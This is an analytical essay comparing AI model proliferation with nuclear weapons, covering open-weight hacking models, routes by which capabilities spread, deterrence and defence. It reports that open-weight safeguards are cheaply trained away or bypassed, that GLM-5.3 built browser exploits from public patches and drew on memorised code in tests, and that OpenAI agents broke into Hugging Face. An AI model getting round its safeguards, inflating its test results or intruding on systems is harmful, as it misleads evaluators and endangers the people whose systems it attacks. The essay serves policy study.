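Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept their most advanced hacking abilities from the general public in 2026. In August the Chinese company Z.ai, or Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and that can carry out some of the same attacks. Unlike a state that keeps its nuclear warheads in storage, an AI developer that withholds a capability has to worry that a stranger will give away a similar one a few months later. The effect of its restraint therefore depends on how soon others get the same capability.

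### A warhead and a model, stage by stage

| Stage | Warhead | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Making the first | Takes industrial plants that produce enriched uranium or plutonium | Takes a large data centre full of advanced chips |
| Making the second | Takes about as much nuclear material again | Takes a copy command |
| Moving it | Means shipping a heavy, radioactive object | Means sending a file or carrying a drive |
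| Hiding it | Easy for a warhead, hard for the plants | Easy for the file, hard for a large data centre |
| Counting it | Inspectors can estimate a maximum from the nuclear material | Nobody can count copies, though inspectors could count chips |
| Using it | Takes a missile or aircraft, and works once | Takes chips and electricity, and works any number of times |
| Destroying it | Inspectors can watch a state dismantle it | Deleting one copy says nothing about the others |

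Nuclear weapons and AI are most alike at the first stage. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that both depend on finite physical inputs, which few states or companies have in quantity. After that they have little in common. The United States spent about $2 billion in 1940s dollars on the Manhattan Project, mostly on plants for producing uranium and plutonium. Every further bomb needed more of the same material, which is partly why the country had only about fifty bombs three years after Hiroshima.

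A second copy of a model costs almost nothing. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 640 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive and takes about an hour and a half to send over a gigabit connection. If everyone with a copy kept sending it to one new person at a time, there would be more than fifty copies within nine hours.

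AI models and warheads differ less in how easily they can be hidden than it seems, since Waltz thought governments could easily hide warheads too. The more important difference is that a treaty can limit a state to a certain number of warheads, but a limit on copies of a file would be meaningless.

Locks also work differently for AI models than for nuclear warheads. Klyman and Piliero describe how the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices lock a warhead until someone enters a code. The nearest equivalent for a model is training it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

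An old model loses value in a way an old warhead does not. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI depends on how well it performs. A year-old hacking model may be useless against a bank that has used a newer model to fix its systems, but it could still work against a hospital that hasn't.

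### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, a program that broke into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. The agency reportedly kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for more than five years so that it could keep using it. In April 2017, an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online, along with other NSA tools.

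North Korean hackers built the EternalBlue exploit into WannaCry, which spread by itself, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. In June Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

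The NSA controlled who used EternalBlue only until somebody else had a copy. It could not get the program back, and the public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers, the group that leaked it, obtained it. The only remedy was to fix the flaw, which also stopped the NSA from using the program on patched computers. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, reportedly after a warning from the agency, but many organisations still hadn't installed it when WannaCry struck two months after its release.

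An attack with a software weapon may also leave the victim with a copy of it, whereas a warhead destroys itself when used. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had begun using versions of other NSA tools in 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from an American attack it had observed.

A leaked hacking model would be harder to neutralise than EternalBlue, which relied on a single flaw and became useless against any computer with the fix. A model that can find new flaws remains useful after each fix. But a large model can't run on an ordinary laptop, as EternalBlue could.

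### Four ways a capability spreads

Published weights are the cheapest route for the recipient, who pays nothing for training and needs only enough chips to run the model. Removing its safeguards takes little skill. In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise reports that safeguards hardly got in the way when it tested earlier open-weight models. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

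A thief gets the same file without paying to train the model, but has to break into a well-defended company or recruit someone inside it. The best-known leak of weights took much less effort. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Thieves may take knowledge instead of weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI.

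Distillation requires access to the original model, a weaker model to train, and computing power. It can be very cheap. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, although the trained model picked up the original's style more than its knowledge. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fake accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would be hard to distinguish from heavy ordinary use.

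Developers disagree about whether distillation is wrong. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg defends it on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe, and argues that American open-weight models can't lead without it.

Independent rediscovery costs the most, because the second developer has to pay for its own chips, researchers and training. It still costs less than developing the capability first, since the second developer knows it can be done and has better methods. Horowitz and Kahn note that more efficient algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

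Keeping a model private rules out publication and makes distillation nearly impossible, because outsiders cannot collect the model's answers. It does not prevent theft or rediscovery. Better security helps against theft, but a developer cannot on its own stop a rival from working out the same methods.

### How far behind the copies are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers, by an average of four months. The average gap is eight points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the overall gap has not clearly narrowed.

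AISI measured the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks on networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

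AISI warns that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the much larger jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also considers the network attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them and because they don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-term planning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

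GLM-5.3 was a better test of that jump. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, it built complete attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests. A Mythos model did so in 56 of 410, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on the same measures. If the result is right, Anthropic's head start in this skill lasted about five months.

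GLM-5.3 was further behind on other tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a broader index of hacking ability and placed it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multistage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But in a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined drew partly on code the model had memorised, so such tests may overstate its ability with unfamiliar software. GLM-5.3 has probably caught up with Mythos Preview in building certain kinds of attack, but not in hacking as a whole.

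*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A gap estimated at four months would then be closer to eight. All these estimates count from a closed model's release, but its developer had it earlier, so the time between the first holder and the public is even longer.

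### One release decides for everyone

Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them. So the danger did restrain Z.ai a little. But Z.ai's two-week delay, not Anthropic's months-long restriction of Mythos Preview, determined when the public got a model that could build this kind of attack.

Suppose several developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently waits between 0 and 24 months, with every length of delay equally likely. A lone developer waits 12 months on average. With three developers the shortest delay averages 6 months, and with five it averages 4. If all but the least cautious developer then doubled their delays, the public would still get the model on the same day.

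The claim that danger itself restrains developers faces a harder test with easily copied AI models than with nuclear weapons. Danger has to restrain the least cautious developer that can build or copy the model, because restraining a typical one achieves much less. The number of holders also depends on what developers decide, because a single developer can raise it from a handful to millions by letting others copy its model.

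The US government's order in June to suspend Anthropic's public models worked because Anthropic still controlled access to them. A similar order to Z.ai would not affect copies people have already downloaded. The White House's voluntary process for reviewing powerful models reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

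Holding back powerful hacking AI is still useful because it gives defenders time. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic has an interest in defending its decision, and finding a flaw isn't the same as fixing it, but a delay of a few months clearly helped defenders. Those who conclude that holding back has become pointless undervalue that delay, though they may be right about the long run. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries that governments can no longer confine such AI to well-meaning users.

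### Punishing a user nobody can identify

The threat of retaliation deters attackers who expect the victim to identify them. A company that sells access to its model can help identify an attacker because it has customers' payment details and records of what they asked. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that attackers can run GLM-5.2 without any commercial provider, and that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass its safeguards.

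Under the simple deterrence formula used for nuclear weapons, a punishment must be 19 times as large as the attacker's gain if the victim would identify and punish the attacker only 5% of the time. A government can threaten another government with losses on that scale, but it has much less to threaten a criminal with, especially one in a country that won't extradite him.

Investigators sometimes identify the attacker. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry seven months after the attack and later charged one of the programmers, but neither step undid any damage. As more people become able to carry out such attacks, each investigation gets harder because there are more suspects. This weakens the version of the distribution explanation in which those who hold a capability check one another, because it relies on punishment.

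The publisher of a model is much easier to identify than its users. Klyman and Piliero suggest making countries answerable for what their companies do, as the Outer Space Treaty does for activities in space. Applied to AI, this could deter a company from publishing a dangerous model, or lead its government to block publication. But the deterrent has to work before the model is published. The same is true of any threat to sabotage a developer's data centre, because destroying the original leaves every copy intact.

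### What a short lead is worth

If others will have the same capability in four months, a developer that holds back can prevent at most four months of harm, but it also gives up at most four months of sales without competition. Suppose holding back prevents harm worth h a month and costs the developer m a month. Over a lead of L months, the benefit is hL and the cost is mL. A developer that cares about both equally should hold back if h is greater than m, however long its lead is.

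A short lead therefore changes the decision only if some cost or benefit does not shrink in proportion to it. The most important example is repairs, since a hospital that needs a year to replace its old computers may gain little from a four-month delay. Setting up a scheme to vet trusted users costs about the same whether it runs for four months or forty. A company may also permanently lose customers to a less careful rival. These all make restraint less attractive as leads shorten.

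Rapid copying could also make the race less intense by reducing what the winner gets. If rivals match every new model within months, being first earns a few months of extra profit instead of lasting control of a market. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if slightly older open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have far less reason to stockpile advanced chips. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner made it easier for both states to pause.

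Developers still seem to treat a lead as valuable, even though rivals can copy it quickly. Zuckerberg accepts that AI companies copy innovations within months, but says that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model. If he is right, copying reduces the gain from each advance but forces companies to keep making new ones, so it may not slow them down. The belief that an early lead in self-improving AI could become permanent also keeps the incentive to lead strong, however quickly rivals have copied ordinary models.

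### When everyone publishes everything

Gan's model of competing labs includes a case of perfect copying, in which every lab immediately publishes whatever it learns about making models more capable. The labs then all work from one shared frontier, and the pressure to race disappears. In the ordinary version, each lab moves too fast because it wants a head start on its rivals and because it counts only its own share of the danger it creates.

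Publication removes the first reason because a discovery moves every lab forward by the same amount. No lab can get ahead, so each of the N labs wins the commercial prize with probability 1/N, however hard it works.

The second reason also disappears, though less obviously. In the ordinary race, a lab that does enough extra research to finish a month sooner gains the whole month but adds only one Nth of the hazard that would result if every lab sped up. When the labs share a frontier, the same extra research moves everyone forward by one Nth of a month. The lab's gain and the hazard it adds are then both one Nth of what they would be if every lab sped up, so the lab weighs them as a single owner of the whole industry would. The hurdle for another month of delay falls to the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, as it does under a common rule.

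With three labs, research then falls from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. If publication removed the contest for the prize but not the second problem, research would fall only to 0.33%. Gan lists three ways in which real publication falls short of this ideal:

- **Lags.** If labs publish late, each discovery gives its owner a temporary head start. With Gan's numbers, a four-month head start over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 40%, so part of the contest returns.
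- **Private research.** A lab that publishes some findings and keeps others can get ahead again. Every lab has this temptation, and publication gives outsiders no way of checking what a lab has left out.
- **Foreign rivals.** Labs in other countries could read everything and publish nothing. They would then have the shared findings plus their own. Gan leaves foreign labs out of the model, and notes that publishing only within one country would require some way of keeping foreigners out.

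Today's open-weight releases also differ from Gan's ideal in that they mostly come from companies that are behind, so the leaders learn little from them and keep their head start. And they reveal a finished model rather than everything its developer learned while making it.

Gan models catastrophe as an AI system escaping control and leaves out harm from outsiders who misuse the published findings. This omission matters a great deal for hacking and biological weapons, because publication could slow the race to build dangerous systems while giving the existing ones to anyone who wants to cause harm.

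### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

If everyone has the same model, defenders have it too. Zuckerberg expects them to come out ahead, and there is good evidence that they gain a lot. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Fourteen were serious, equal to almost a fifth of the serious Firefox flaws that its developer, Mozilla, fixed in all of 2025. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

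Software defenders also benefit from cheap copying. Mozilla can send a finished fix to hundreds of millions of users for almost nothing. Each fix permanently removes a flaw, and if a program has a limited number of serious flaws, defenders could eventually find most of them.

But a published fix helps attackers until users receive it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before they reach users. The model read these changes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited it. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October.

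Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, so a criminal starting from nothing would have to spend more than $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed.

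The speed matters because an attacker has to finish before the update arrives. If users get a fix seven days after the code becomes public, an attack that takes 30 days to build comes too late, but one that takes two days leaves them exposed for five. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Faster updates would restore the defenders' advantage, as would keeping fixes private until they are ready to install. Keeping code private altogether is less reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code is not public.

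Browsers are among the easiest programs to update. WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had had two months to install a free fix. The Next Web quotes an expert, Papadatos, who objects that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. It also reports that the AI company Hugging Face, a technically skilled victim, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Equal access therefore probably helps large software companies and skilled users most, while organisations with old equipment fall further behind. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence, and nobody else seems to have measured it.

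Biology is less favourable to defenders. In January 2020 Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it only in December, after trials in tens of thousands of people, and by then the disease had killed more than 1.5 million. AI can shorten the design stage, but that was already the shortest, and people still have to test the vaccine and manufacture and inject every dose.

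An attacker using biology must also do physical work, such as obtaining materials and growing the pathogen safely. But a contagious pathogen then copies itself at no expense to the attacker, while each dose of vaccine takes money and time to make. Attackers and defenders can both copy software cheaply, but in biology only the attacker has this advantage, and only after completing the physical stages. Giving everyone the same model would therefore not help attackers and defenders equally.

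### Where physical limits remain

Zuckerberg expects governments to control physical materials more easily than the spread of knowledge. For a pathogen, a chemical weapon or a nuclear bomb, a model supplies only instructions and advice, and the person who receives them still needs equipment and ingredients. Controls on these work much as they do for nuclear material, though less well for biology. Uranium is far easier to guard than a pathogen, because a small sample of a pathogen can grow and a laboratory producing one can look like any other.

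Hacking requires no such materials, but it does need computing power. The weights of GLM-5.3 Flash alone, at two bytes per parameter, would fill the memory of eight 80-gigabyte chips. Tom's Hardware notes that running the full GLM-5.3 at a useful speed, with its safeguards removed, would take an enormous amount of computing power. But people can rent chips at a modest price. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, against about $85 with the closed models it compared them with.

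Computing power therefore limits how many attacks someone can run more than whether they can run one. At $1,000 per attack on Firefox, a gang with $100,000 could pay for a hundred, while a government or a large company could spend millions of dollars searching for flaws. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that defenders will usually have more computing power. That advantage helps them less when one successful attack is enough to do the damage. The limit also weakens over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the best models by a year or less.

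The strongest physical limit is on building the most advanced models in the first place. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this gives governments the kind of control they have over plutonium. Smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn think chip controls gain time, and that the useful question is how to use it.

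The comparison with nuclear weapons still partly holds until a rival catches up or the weights are leaked or stolen. During that period, only a few developers have the newest capability, their data centres are visible and vulnerable, and their leads and their trust in one another affect how they behave. On present estimates, the period lasts between four months and a year.
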